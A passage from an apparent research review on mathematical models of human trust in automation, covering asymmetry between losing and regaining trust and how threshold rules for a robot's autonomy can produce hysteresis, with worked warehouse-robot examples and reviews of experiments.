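Some people did not fit the model well. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed and settled roughly as predicted; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and "disbelievers", whose trust was always low. Recovery speed has no clear meaning for the four people who reported almost no trust throughout, because they had hardly any to lose.

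### Estimating trust while the robot works

The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), described in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016), estimates a supervisor's trust every few seconds. It assigns a probability to each possible level of trust and updates these probabilities in two steps.

First, it predicts how trust will change from how well the robot is doing:

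expected change = bias + (weight 1 × current performance) + (weight 2 × change in performance)

The software then compares the prediction with what the supervisor does. If she takes over the controls, it assigns more probability to the trust levels at which she would be likely to do so. It allows for other reasons to take over, such as sending the robot to a new target. It also uses her own reports, whether she presses a button to say that her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, or gives a full rating.

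The formula has no separate step size for failures, but fitting it to a person's data can produce one. For one supervisor in Xu's study, the bias was −0.0089, the first weight 0.0153 and the second 0.0029. Performance is 1 when the robot works well and 0 when it fails, so the expected changes for each three-second period are:

| What the robot does | Expected change in trust |
|---|---|
| Keeps working well | +0.0064 |
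| Starts to fail | −0.0118 |
| Keeps failing | −0.0089 |
| Starts to work again | +0.0093 |

A minute of failure would lower this supervisor's trust by about 0.18, and the robot would need to work well for about 84 seconds to restore it, so recovery is only modestly slower than loss.

Fitting the model to the data could have produced a different result. A bias of −0.00765 would have made the supervisor's steady gains and losses equal, and a bias closer to zero would have made the gains larger than the losses. Xu reports only informally that many other participants had similar attitudes, so this is evidence of asymmetry in one person and a hint of it in others.

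Xu's data came from 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. He fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and tested it on the last five. Its typical error was 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. Lee and Moray's equation had an error of 0.32 when Xu fitted it to each person using the drone's record of its failures. The error was 0.14 when he fitted the equation to everyone at once and included extra information about how well the drone was doing.

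OPTIMo mostly did better than Lee and Moray's equation in Xu's test and worse in Guo and Yang's. The two tests used different tasks, and only Xu let OPTIMo use interventions. Neither result shows which model would work better for a new robot.

### Is a model with asymmetry evidence for asymmetry?

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review eleven mathematical models, and only Guo and Yang's gives successes and failures separate weights. Most of the others make trust depend on performance or on beliefs about the machine, without treating good and bad outcomes differently.

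Researchers have tested these models unevenly. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass write in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* that most computational trust models have been checked by whether they reproduce experimental data, such as trust ratings, how often people relied on the machine, or overall performance. Some models in the review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues rest on a single laboratory task, and the reviewers consider some quantities in Itoh and Tanaka's model, such as faith, poorly defined. The reviewers' own example has a worse problem, because one part of its formula gives an operator more trust when the automation performs badly.

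A model that reproduces old data can still mispredict the effect of changing the system. Clare's model of people supervising several unmanned vehicles, described by Hussein and colleagues, predicted that supervisors who started with less trust would do better because they would intervene more. In an experiment, lowering initial trust made no overall difference to performance and led to more errors. It helped only frequent video gamers, who may have had attention to spare for the extra interventions.

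Simulations have a further problem when their builders choose the asymmetry in advance. In a two-rate model with b larger than a, trust always falls faster than it recovers, however real people behave. Kalluri, for example, set the loss rate in his simulation to produce a ratio of losses to gains between 1.3 and 1.7.

A model can provide evidence that trust falls faster than it recovers if researchers estimate the responses to success and failure separately, so that the two could turn out equal. Guo and Yang did this and found larger weights for failure in most participants, but the difference may only reflect how people use the rating scale. The ratio of the average loss to the average gain is no more reliable as evidence, because once trust has settled, that ratio depends only on how often the machine fails.

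*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test. Fifty-one people each supervised a ring of simulated robots searching for survivors and chose the ring's width. A narrow ring detected survivors more reliably but moved more slowly. The researchers fitted one equation to how trust changed when the robots did well and another to how it changed when they did badly. They also made performance matter less near the ends of the trust scale, which reduces the risk of mistaking a lack of room on the scale for a difference between how people gain and lose trust.

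They classed 59.2% of people as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by about four to one, which supports asymmetry as a tendency. But most people were neither, so a single model with a large b would misrepresent them. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated losses and gains separately and found no clear asymmetry.

The speed formula suggests a test that depends less on how people use the scale. Experimenters could lower a machine's reliability, wait for ratings to settle, then raise the reliability again, and compare how many tasks trust takes to close half the gap in each direction. Those numbers stay the same even if someone's ratings are always 20 points too low or cover only half the scale. With b six times as large as a, the times in the example were 6.6 and 10.7 tasks, a difference that a moderately large experiment should detect. With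 b only twice as large, they were about 11 and 13, and random variation in when the failures occurred could easily hide the difference.

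## How does asymmetric trust produce hysteresis when it decides a robot's autonomy?

The simplest rule for letting trust decide a robot's autonomy is to give the robot more autonomy the more its operator trusts it. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes such a rule for a simulated rescue team of one person and two robots. A robot sometimes receives an order that conflicts with its plan, for example because its sensors have detected a gas leak that the person can't. The paper defines the robot's autonomy level as the probability that it then sticks to its plan. The software estimates the person's trust from the record of commands and, while the team is working smoothly, keeps the autonomy level proportional to that trust.

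Li and Zhang warn against only matching the robots' autonomy to the operator's trust. An operator with little trust in the robots may micromanage them or stop using them, and lowering the robots' autonomy leaves much of their ability unused. Li and Zhang therefore have the robots try to rebuild trust as well. Their experiment with 16 students doesn't show how much harm matching alone would do, because the comparison robots kept a fixed autonomy level, based on the trust each student reported after practice.

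A worked example shows how the harm could arise. Suppose software in the warehouse measures the operator's trust, T, exactly and lets the robot drive itself whenever T is at least 0.6. Below that, she steers with the joystick. Her screen still shows which way the robot would have gone, so after every aisle she can tell whether it would have succeeded. Her trust follows the two-rate model, in which a success closes a fraction *a* of the gap between T and 1, and a failure removes a fraction *b* of T. The numbers are invented, so the example shows what follows from the assumptions but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in real warehouses.

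### Slow trust and the lag loop

Suppose first that the operator learns as much from her screen as from watching the robot drive, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.30 in both modes. Her trust is 0.80 before the robot fails twice in a row. The first failure lowers it to 0.56, which ends the robot's autonomy, and the second lowers it to 0.39.

The gap between her trust and 1 is now 0.608, and it has to shrink to 0.4 before the robot can drive itself again. Each success leaves 95% of the gap, so she needs the smallest n for which

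0.608 × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.4

which is 9. If a and b were both 0.30, the same two failures would again take her trust to 0.39, but two successes would be enough to restore the robot's autonomy. If both were 0.05, two failures would lower her trust only to 0.72, and the robot would never stop driving itself.

Suppose the robot's reliability falls steadily from 95% to 80% and then rises steadily back to 95%. The table shows the operator's average trust, which smooths out random variation from aisle to aisle.

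| Speed of change | Robot loses autonomy at | Robot regains autonomy at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point per aisle | 81% | 95%, on the third aisle after reliability gets there |
| 0.1 points per aisle | about 89% | about 91% |
| 0.01 points per aisle | about 89.9% | about 90.1% |

If we plot autonomy against reliability, the first row forms a wide box. As reliability falls, the robot keeps driving itself until reliability reaches 81%. As reliability rises again, the robot doesn't resume driving itself until reliability reaches 95%. At 90% reliability, the robot therefore drives itself if reliability has been falling but not if it has been rising. In the third row, the box is very narrow.

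The box closes because T*, the level where average trust settles, has only one value for each reliability. When reliability changes slowly, trust stays close to T*, and the robot has autonomy whenever T* is at least 0.6. Putting the formula for T* into that condition gives

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) ≥ 0.6

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) ≥ 1.5 × b / a

The left side is the odds of success, the average number of successes per failure. When b is six times a, the robot needs odds of at least 9, which is a reliability of 90%. That limit is the same whether reliability is falling or rising.

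Asymmetry alone therefore produces a lag loop but no lasting hysteresis. A lag loop doesn't require asymmetry, since trust that rises and falls in equal steps also takes time to catch up.

Some published models can produce only a lag loop because they assume that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted one such model to data from 16 people in a driving simulator. In their model, a driver uses the automation if her trust is above a personal threshold, her sense of risk is below another, or her workload is above a third. For 13 of the 16 people, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on. This gives some support for thresholds, although for three of those 13 the fitted model never crossed one. Lasting hysteresis depends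 most on whether trust changes differently with the automation on and off, which Jeevanandam and Jain plan to test.

The pilot model by Raeth and Reising has a similar limit. In one simulated mission, an experienced pilot left 29% of the work to the automation during a first fault and only 14% during a second. Raeth and Reising attribute such growing declines to rising danger and to the record of earlier faults, which the model stores as a moving average. But they set the automation's faults and performance in advance, so the pilot's choice of mode does not affect what he learns next. Nothing in the model keeps his use of the automation low once the old faults drop out of the average.

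### When manual control earns the robot less trust

Suppose instead that the operator gives the robot less credit while she is steering. When the screen shows that the robot would have taken a clear path, she thinks she had the aisle under control anyway, so a success closes only 2% of the gap instead of 5%. When it shows that the robot would have hit a shelf, her trust falls by the usual 30%. This is a mild form of mode-dependent evidence, since she still sees every outcome but learns less from the good ones.

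The condition for autonomy now depends on who is driving. A robot that is already driving itself keeps its autonomy, on average, if its reliability is at least 90%, as before. For a robot in manual mode, b is 15 times as large as a, so it needs odds of at least 1.5 × 15 = 22.5, which is a reliability of about 95.7%.

Between those limits, each mode sustains itself. The next table shows where average trust settles in each mode and what the robot does if its reliability changes very slowly.

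| Reliability | Trust settles at, if the robot drives | Trust settles at, if the operator drives | Who drives as reliability falls | Who drives as reliability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.89 | 0.77 | Robot | Robot |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.56 | Robot | Operator |
| 92% | 0.66 | 0.43 | Robot | Operator |
| 85% | 0.49 | 0.27 | Operator | Operator |

The row for 95% reliability describes the warehouse robot. If the robot is already driving itself, the operator's trust settles well above the 0.6 needed for autonomy, so the robot keeps driving itself. If dust on the sensor has put it in manual mode for a while, her average trust settles at 0.56 after the repair and stays below 0.6 however long she waits.

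The same calculation gives a loop even when trust rises and falls in equal steps, so the loop does not require asymmetric trust. If a failure lowers trust by only 5%, successes and failures have equal weight while the robot drives.

| Loss after a failure (b) | Who is driving | b / a | Odds of success needed | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Robot | 6 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.30 | Operator | 15 | 22.5 | 95.7% |
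| 0.05 | Robot | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.05 | Operator | 2.5 | 3.75 | 79% |

For both values of b, the odds of success that a robot needs to regain autonomy are 2.5 times the odds it needs to keep it. This factor is the ratio of the trust that a success earns in the two modes, 0.05/0.02. It doesn't depend on b, because b multiplies both limits equally. The mode's effect on the evidence therefore sets the width of the loop, measured in odds, and the asymmetry moves the whole loop toward higher reliabilities.

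Asymmetry narrows the loop from 19 percentage points to about 6, but the loop's position matters more than its width. With equal steps, a 95% reliable robot is far above both limits and always gets its autonomy back. With b at 0.30, the same robot falls inside the loop and may not get it back. A robot that people are willing to use at all is probably quite reliable, so strong asymmetry puts the loop where it can most often keep robots from regaining autonomy.

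Milder asymmetry may not be enough to keep a good robot stuck in manual control. If b were 0.10, only twice as large as a, the limits would be 75% and 88%, and the warehouse robot would regain its autonomy without help. It would get stuck only if manual control reduced the effect of successes much more than it does in this example.

### What chance failures do

A single failure can have a large effect that average trust doesn't show. The operator's trust in a 95% reliable robot that drives itself averages 0.76. From that level, one failure lowers trust to 0.53 and ends the robot's autonomy. The robot is still 95% reliable, which means it fails about once every 20 aisles.

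Because trust grows more slowly in manual mode, the operator then has to see eight successes in a row before the robot can drive itself again. The chance of that is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If a failure interrupts the run, she needs another 19 to 23 straight successes, depending on when the failure occurs, and the chance of a run that long is 31% to 38%.

After a long run of successes, a robot can fail once and keep its autonomy, because trust above about 0.86 stays at or above 0.6 after one failure. A robot starting at 0.76 needs 11 straight successes to reach 0.86, and there is a 43% chance that it fails first. A robot that has only just regained its autonomy needs about 20, so it is more likely to fail before it gets that far. Two warehouses could therefore have identical robots, both 95% reliable all year, with one driving itself and the other not, only because their last few failures happened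 at different times.

Chance also makes lasting hysteresis less permanent than the averages suggest. Smaller steps reduce this effect. If every step were a tenth as large, with a at 0.005 or 0.002 and b at 0.03, the limits would stay at 90% and 95.7%, because they depend only on the ratios between steps. But it would take eight failures in a row to bring trust from 0.76 to below 0.6, so the robot would rarely lose its autonomy by bad luck.

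Getting out of manual mode would be easier. Trust there averages 0.56 and varies by about 0.05 through chance, so a good run would probably raise it above 0.6 eventually. But for a robot near the lower limit, at 91%, trust averages 0.63 when it drives itself and 0.40 when it doesn't, so a bad run could easily end its autonomy, and it would hardly ever regain it by chance.

Luck cannot restore trust if manual control gives the operator no evidence about the robot. The original warehouse operator is in this position because she has no screen showing where the robot would have gone. Both a and b are zero in manual mode, so her trust stays where it was when she took over. There is no upper limit to calculate, because no reliability is high enough to restore the robot's autonomy.

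Under those conditions, even a robot that is 99% reliable would eventually stop driving itself and never start again unless someone stepped in. The operator's trust would usually stay above 0.6 after one failure. But about one failure in seven would come so soon after another that trust falls below 0.6, and this would typically happen within several hundred aisles.

### Do failures count less under manual control too?

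The example assumes that the operator discounts the robot's successes, but not its failures, while she is steering. She may discount its failures too. In a study described by NC State University, participants read about failures and divided the blame among a person, a robot and the surroundings. They blamed the robot almost as much as the person when it was autonomous, but almost as little as the surroundings when it was not.

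Blame for an imagined failure isn't the same as a loss of trust, but the finding suggests that b could also be smaller in manual mode. The result depends on how much smaller:

- If failures keep their full effect, the limits are 90% and 95.7%, as above.
- If manual control reduces the effect of successes and failures equally, so that a is 0.02 and b is 0.12, both limits are 90%. Trust recovers more slowly in manual mode, but there is no lasting hysteresis.
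- If it reduces failures more than successes, with b at 0.06, a robot in manual mode regains autonomy above about 82% but loses it again below 90%. Between those figures neither mode sustains itself, and the robot keeps switching back and forth.

Lasting hysteresis therefore requires evidence in manual mode to be both weaker and less favorable to the robot. Researchers would need to measure how favorable that evidence is, as well as how much trust people gain from successes under manual control.

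### Does it matter that autonomy switches on and off?

The threshold is a bigger simplification than it looks. Under the matching rule that Li and Zhang describe, autonomy rises and falls gradually with trust. Suppose the warehouse robot drives itself in a share T of aisles, chosen at random, so that it drives three aisles in four when trust is 0.75. On average, a success then closes a fraction 0.02 + 0.03T of the gap, and trust settles where gains and losses balance:

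p(0.02 + 0.03T)(1 − T) = (1 − p) × 0.30 × T

Dividing both sides by T leaves a constant on the right and a quantity on the left that always falls as T rises. The two sides can be equal at only one value of T, so trust can settle at only one level. For a 95% reliable robot, that level is about 0.73, and trust drifts back toward it from any starting point.

Gradual matching therefore removes the lasting hysteresis in this example, even though the robot still gains less trust under manual control. This is because a robot with slightly too little trust still drives more than half the aisles, and its successes there help make up the shortfall. Under the threshold rule, it would drive none of those aisles.

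Gradual control may also reduce the operator's workload. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) describes a method that adjusts a mobile robot's autonomy according to two-way trust between the person and the robot. Operators had a 14.3% lower workload with this method than with a simple switch between human and robot control. This doesn't show that the robot regained autonomy sooner.

Some tasks can't be divided so finely, and some allocation rules create an implicit threshold. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2023) propose a "ladder of trust", in which each team member has a trust score that changes during a mission. If the best teammate for a job has a low score, it may be better to give the job to the next best. A robot whose score is slightly too low could then lose the whole job, along with the chance to raise its score by doing it well. Baber and colleagues tested the idea on four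 simulated agents in a maze, and trust scores rose and fell as they expected, but they didn't examine whether a robot's score could get stuck at a low level.

### What if the threshold itself moves?

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that the trust a robot needs should depend on the situation. They want teams to agree before a mission on when a robot's autonomy will change, and to set measurable thresholds if the system will make the change itself. An unreliable drone flying near civilians would drop to a lower level of autonomy, while a slow rover mapping an empty building might keep full autonomy.

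This is sensible, but in the warehouse example a temporary precaution can have a lasting effect. Suppose the robot is 95% reliable and driving itself, and the operator's trust is at 0.76. Visitors arrive, and the software raises the threshold to 0.8 until they leave. The operator takes over, and her trust begins to drift toward 0.56, where it settles in manual mode. After about 46 aisles, it has on average fallen below 0.6. If the visitors leave after that, the threshold returns to normal but the robot stays in manual mode, even though it has not become less reliable or had an unlucky run of failures.

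Webb and Hunt would have the system monitor trust throughout a mission and act when it falls too low, which might catch this. A simpler precaution would be to restore the robot's earlier level of autonomy when the visitors leave and let the operator's trust adjust from there.

Thresholds can also produce lasting hysteresis when the evidence is the same in both modes. Victor Riley, quoted by Raeth and Reising, suggested that pilots who can do a task by hand will switch automation off quickly when it fails and switch it back on more slowly once it recovers. The automation mainly reduces these pilots' workload, so its failure matters more to them than its recovery.

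Two thresholds can represent this. Suppose the warehouse robot loses autonomy when trust falls below 0.6 and regains it only when trust reaches 0.7, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.30 in both modes. It then keeps its autonomy as long as its reliability is at least 90%, but needs about 93.3% to regain it. Engineers often build a gap like this into switches to stop them from switching rapidly back and forth. The gap would make the robot in the earlier example change modes less often, but wait longer in manual mode each time.

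### Would the loop be the same for everyone?

People differ in how they gain and lose trust, so the same threshold would produce different hysteresis loops for different operators. Williams and colleagues found pessimists, optimists and a larger ambivalent group. Even in the model they fitted to the ambivalent group, a shortfall in the robots' performance affected trust about 2.7 times as much as an equal surplus.

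If operators' asymmetry varies this much, the same robot might get stuck in manual mode with one operator but not with another. An average over all operators would describe neither case well. A warehouse manager who saw the robot driving itself on one shift but not the next might look for a fault in the robot, when the difference lies in how the two operators respond to its failures.

### A model of trust based on magnets

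In all of these examples, hysteresis comes from the rule that links trust to autonomy. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, instead treat trust itself as having hysteresis. They start from the behavior of iron, which stays partly magnetized when the magnetic field around it weakens.

In their version, trust takes the place of magnetization. Each time someone uses an autonomous system, she compares what it did with what she expected. Results that meet or exceed her expectations build up in one direction and disappointments in the other, and trust follows a loop between distrust at the bottom and calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, at the top. Unrein and colleagues made the curve for losing trust steeper than the curve for regaining it because earlier studies had found that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones.

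The model adds two ideas to the two-rate model. One is that trust is hard to change at either extreme, and gets harder to change the longer it stays there. An operator who has distrusted a robot for a year would need more good experiences to change her mind than one who has distrusted it for a day. In the two-rate model, an operator whose trust is 0.53 needs the same eight successes whether she has distrusted the robot for a day or a year. Guo and Yang's model comes closer because its steps shrink as a person sees more outcomes, but their size doesn't depend on how long she has distrusted the robot.

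The other idea is that first experiences can't be undone. Trust starts at a neutral point, moves up or down from there and never returns to it, because the operator now has expectations based on what she has seen the robot do. She may come to trust the robot again after a bad start, but she won't be in the position of someone who has never used it.

Unrein and colleagues present no data to support these proposals. They give no equations for the curves, so the model can't predict how many successes a robot would need after a failure. As evidence for growing resistance, they cite the 2013 driving experiment by Desai and colleagues, which they take to show that errors do more damage at the very beginning of the interaction than after long use. But participants already knew the robot by the time of its early failures.

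It is also unclear which kind of hysteresis the model describes. Unrein and colleagues write of a delayed effect, which suggests that the loop comes from a lag. Hysteresis in iron is lasting, because the iron stays magnetized however slowly the field changes. Steady good performance would be enough to restore trust if it is only delayed, but if trust behaves like iron, waiting won't restore it, and the robot would have to exceed the operator's expectations by more than it once needed to.

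Unrein and colleagues assume that the operator has to keep working with the system even when she distrusts it, and they say this makes recovery possible. The warehouse operator doesn't have to, because she can always pick up the joystick.

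## Do operators show hysteresis when they choose between manual and automatic control themselves?

In the warehouse example, software changed the robot's mode when the operator's trust crossed a threshold. Operators who choose the mode themselves also consider how well they could do the job by hand. Gao and Lee's mathematical model of this choice produces hysteresis even though the simulated operator's trust rises and falls at the same rate.

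### From belief to choice of mode

The model is a mathematical version of Lee and See's account of how beliefs shape trust and reliance. It also draws on decision field theory, in which a person's preference for one option over another builds until it crosses a threshold and they act on it.

The operator starts with a belief, B, about how able the automation is. When she can see how well it works, her belief moves toward its true ability, C, at each step n:

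B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] / b₁

When she can't see how well it works, her belief drifts back to what it was at the start, B(0):

B(n) = B(n−1) + [B(0) − B(n−1)] / b₀

Her trust, T, follows her belief:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n−1) + s B(n) + ε(n)

Each step closes a share s of the gap between trust and belief. The last term, ε, represents random fluctuations, such as those from her attention wandering. Since s is the same whether trust is rising or falling, the model has no trust asymmetry.

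Her self-confidence, SC, follows a belief about her own ability in the same way. Her preference for automation, P, is the difference between the two:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

The operator turns the automation off only when P falls below −θ and turns it on only when P rises above +θ. Between those thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

Suppose ability runs from 0 to 1, the operator's is always 0.6, and she can see how well both she and the automation would do. Without random fluctuations, P settles at the automation's ability minus 0.6. With θ at 0.27, the value Gao and Lee chose, she turns the automation off when its ability falls below 0.33 and back on when it rises above 0.87. If its ability is 0.8, it would do better than she would, but she uses it only if she was already using it. These limits stay the same however slowly ability changes, so the hysteresis is lasting.

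Random fluctuations weaken the hysteresis. In the conditions where Gao and Lee assumed the least noise, trust and self-confidence each fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. (The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, but its thresholds only make sense if 0.1 is the standard deviation.) If the automation is better than the operator by 0.1, P averages 0.1 and varies by about 0.16. By a rough calculation, an operator in manual mode would then cross the upper threshold by chance after about 10 steps, while an operator in automatic mode would take about 100 steps to cross the lower threshold. After a few dozen steps, the operator's earlier mode would hardly matter, and the operator would be using the automation about 90% of the time.

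### How well does the model fit?

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a version of the juice pasteurization plant in four-minute trials. On each of the second and third days, participants had six trials without faults and then ten in which faults grew steadily larger. Half had faults in the automatic controls on the second day and in the manual controls on the third, and the rest had the opposite order. Some participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise.

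Across the four conditions, the model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in how much people relied on the automation. Its predictions of trust correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 to 0.90.

The next table shows how much each part of the model contributes. For all but the last row, Gao and Lee changed one value at a time in the condition with a 79% fit.

| Parameter | What it sets | Value used | Fit with other values |
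|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Preference needed to switch modes | 0.27 | 6% at 0; 4% at 0.7 |
| s | How quickly trust follows belief | 0.5 | 38% at 0; 77% at 1 |
| b₁ | How poorly the display shows ability | 2 | 80% at 1; 35% at 100 |
| σ | Size of the random fluctuations | 0.1 | 48% at 0 |
| z | Preference for automation at the start | 0.3 | 75% at −0.8; 77% at 0; 29% at 0.8 |
| b₀ | How slowly belief returns to its starting level when ability is hidden | 50 | About 5% worse in one condition at very low or high values; no worse in the other three |

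The threshold matters most. Without it, simulated operators kept switching between manual and automatic control during a trial, while real operators spent almost every trial entirely in one mode. With a threshold of 0.7, simulated operators never changed their first choice.

How quickly trust changes matters much less, since the model still fits at 77% if trust follows belief immediately. Gao and Lee took their value of 0.5 from Lee and Moray's work on a similar plant, so this test adds little evidence for inertia. They chose several of the other values by searching for a good fit to the same data, and they say the model needs testing on other tasks.

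The threshold result is also weaker evidence of hysteresis than it looks. Every trial began in automatic mode, and the automation's ability didn't change during it. If participants had compared their trust with their self-confidence once per trial, picked a mode and kept it, they would have spent each trial in one mode, as the real participants did, but their choice would not have depended on the mode they had used before. In the version of the model without a threshold, operators reconsider throughout the trial, so its poor fit doesn't rule out this explanation. However, Lee and Moray's finding that earlier use of automation helps predict present use suggests that some reluctance to switch carries over between trials.

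The faults grew over ten trials but ended all at once, because the next day began without any. The data can therefore show how large a fault had to be before people gave up on the automation, but not how small it had to become before they would use it again. Half of the participants had the automatic faults on the last day, so the study could not observe any recovery in them.

Earlier studies found that use of automation follows a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against trust minus self-confidence, with one level of use for each difference. This doesn't rule out hysteresis, because Gao and Lee's simulated operators, who have the two thresholds built in, produce almost the same kind of curve (R² = 0.97). A single curve averages people who haven't yet left automatic mode with people who haven't yet returned to it, so researchers would have to plot the two groups separately to see a gap between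 them.

### When turning the automation off hides it

Gao and Lee also simulated automation that was better than manual control, became worse during a fault and then recovered. In one version, operators could always see how well the automation was working. In the other, the evidence they had depended on whether they were using manual or automatic control.

Reliance was the same in both versions until the fault ended. Many operators then stayed in manual mode for a while because trust and reliance have inertia. Those who could see that the automation had recovered went back to it, while those who couldn't were more likely to stay in manual.

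Gao and Lee use this to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In their reading, trust in Lee and Moray's automatic pump recovered only partly, while people in studies by Riley and by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh returned to automation promptly after it recovered from a failure. They suggest that trust in the pump may have recovered less because the evidence operators saw depended on the control mode, and that the automation in the other studies was easier to judge without using it.

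This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The pump result concerns trust and the other two concern use, and people can start using a machine again before they fully trust it. The evidence operators get also depends on the procedure, so a pump controller that provides mode-dependent evidence in a factory may not do so in an experiment. When Gao and Lee fitted their own data, for example, they treated the plant's automation as always visible, because every trial began with it switched on and participants could see how it was performing before they took over.

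The simulation also depends on what people believe about automation they can't see, which the experiment could not measure because its automation was always visible. With b₀ at 50, an operator who has turned the automation off loses half of her new distrust in about 34 steps, because her belief drifts back to its starting level. If she began with a high opinion of the automation, she will eventually try it again. With b₀ at 1, she would return to her first opinion as soon as she took over, and with a very high value she would keep her latest opinion indefinitely. All of these values fit the data about equally well, so how long an operator would stay in manual mode is an assumption of the model.

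A high b₀ seems more realistic for the warehouse operator. She remembers the collision, and a month with the joystick gives her no particular reason to return to her original opinion of the robot.

Mode-dependent evidence can also keep automation on when it shouldn't be. In the plant, operators could judge their own manual control only by using it. When Gao and Lee gave simulated operators a strong initial preference for automation and a low opinion of their own ability, the fit fell to 29%. An equally strong preference for manual control hardly changed the fit, because those operators could still see the automation's capability and correct their initial opinion. Operators who underrate themselves may keep using failing automation because they never find out that they could do better manually.

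### Is it enough to see the machine improve?

The model implies that people will return to a machine if they can always see how well it works. Three experiments at Dalhousie University suggest that this may hold for people's behavior, but less so for the trust they report.

Rittenberg and colleagues gave participants 300 trials with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100% or fell from 100 to 50%. Trust fell in both groups. A Dalhousie University article about the study reports that people with the improving aid kept losing trust even after it became perfect. The article suggests that they learned early to ignore the aid and checked it less and less, so they didn't notice it getting better. This would resemble mode-dependent evidence, except that their own inattention would hide the improvement.

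However, the experiment did not measure how often people checked the aid, and checking would have been difficult because participants got no feedback on their answers. They also became more accurate as the aid improved, which suggests that they were still following some of its advice rather than ignoring it completely.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured how often people followed an aid as its reliability changed. Eighty people judged whether a picture was more blue or more orange, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid improved over time for one group and declined for the other. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, the rate of switching to its answer tended to rise with the improving aid, by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials, and fall with the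 declining one, by about 3 points. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant on its own. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups.

This design comes close to a test for hysteresis, because both groups met the same six levels of reliability, one in rising order and the other in falling order. If people rely on an aid more while it is getting worse than while it is getting better, the group with the declining aid should have followed its advice more often on average. Holland and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' averages, either in use of the aid or in trust. With 40 people in each group, they could have missed a small hysteresis loop. Hysteresis is also least likely in a task like this one, because people saw the aid's advice on every trial and could follow or reject it without changing any setting.

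Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the experiment with another 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow reliability. It stayed roughly constant in both groups and was higher in the group that started with the perfect aid. But people's accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, so they seem to have kept using it.

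A lasting first impression explains the difference in trust between the groups better than hysteresis does. Hysteresis could produce the same difference in the groups' averages, but a hysteresis loop also requires trust to change as reliability does, and here trust barely changed. The difference may be less certain than it appears, because the analysis seems to treat ratings from the same person as if they came from different people.

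Clear feedback therefore isn't always enough to make people's trust catch up with an improving machine. Software that set the aid's autonomy from these ratings would have given it no more autonomy at the end than at the beginning, even though people's behavior had begun to change.

### Has anyone tested for the whole loop?

To show hysteresis in mode choice, an experimenter would lower a machine's reliability in steps, raise it again through the same steps, and record which mode each operator uses at every level. A search found no experiment of this kind, but several experiments include parts of this design.

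McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, measured how people actually allocated control. Participants followed moving targets on a display and could update each one by hand or assign it to an automatic tracker. In the second study, they started with either a highly reliable or a moderately reliable tracker. With fewer targets, some participants used the tracker less if they had started with the less reliable version. With more targets, most participants kept assigning them to the tracker whichever version they had.

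This is evidence that history can affect how much work people give a machine, at least when they could manage without it. It doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted. People could assign the tracker a single target and see how it did, which should help them recover from a bad start. A tracker with only a few targets is like the warehouse robot that drives itself in some of the aisles, because people still have some chance to see it work well.

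Experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues raised and lowered reliability for the same people. As Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, describe them, participants classified ships with an automated adviser and learned after each one whether the adviser had been right. They then estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct. The experiments changed its reliability without warning:

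| Experiment | Reliability of the adviser |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 ships |
| 2 | Alternating between 95 and 55% every 40 ships, or 75% throughout |
| 3 | 90% for 40 ships, then 30, 50 or 70% for 40, then 90% again for 80 |

On average, people's estimates moved toward the true reliability but lagged behind it and didn't reach it. This supports a lag loop in beliefs about reliability, but it doesn't show lasting hysteresis, since the estimates might have caught up if each phase had lasted longer. Strickland and colleagues also report that the adviser's latest answers had a large effect on people's estimates. Old failures should therefore gradually lose their influence as long as new evidence keeps arriving.

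Participants could accept or reject each recommendation but had no automatic mode to leave and return to. These experiments therefore test only the first step of Gao and Lee's model, from ability to belief, and not the step with the two thresholds. The alternating design would come closest to a full test if the adviser could also act on its own. Even then, it couldn't show where people switch, because it has only two levels of reliability.

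Desai and colleagues let people switch modes while a robot's reliability fell and recovered, but its reliability changed abruptly, and the published timings don't include how soon people returned to the autonomous mode.

The evidence for hysteresis in operators' own choices is indirect. People's beliefs lag behind changes in reliability, and their first experiences with a machine can affect how much they use it later. In Gao and Lee's model, two thresholds or mode-dependent evidence could turn these effects into lasting hysteresis, but no experiment described here has shown this happening.

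### Do people change a software agent's settings after an error?

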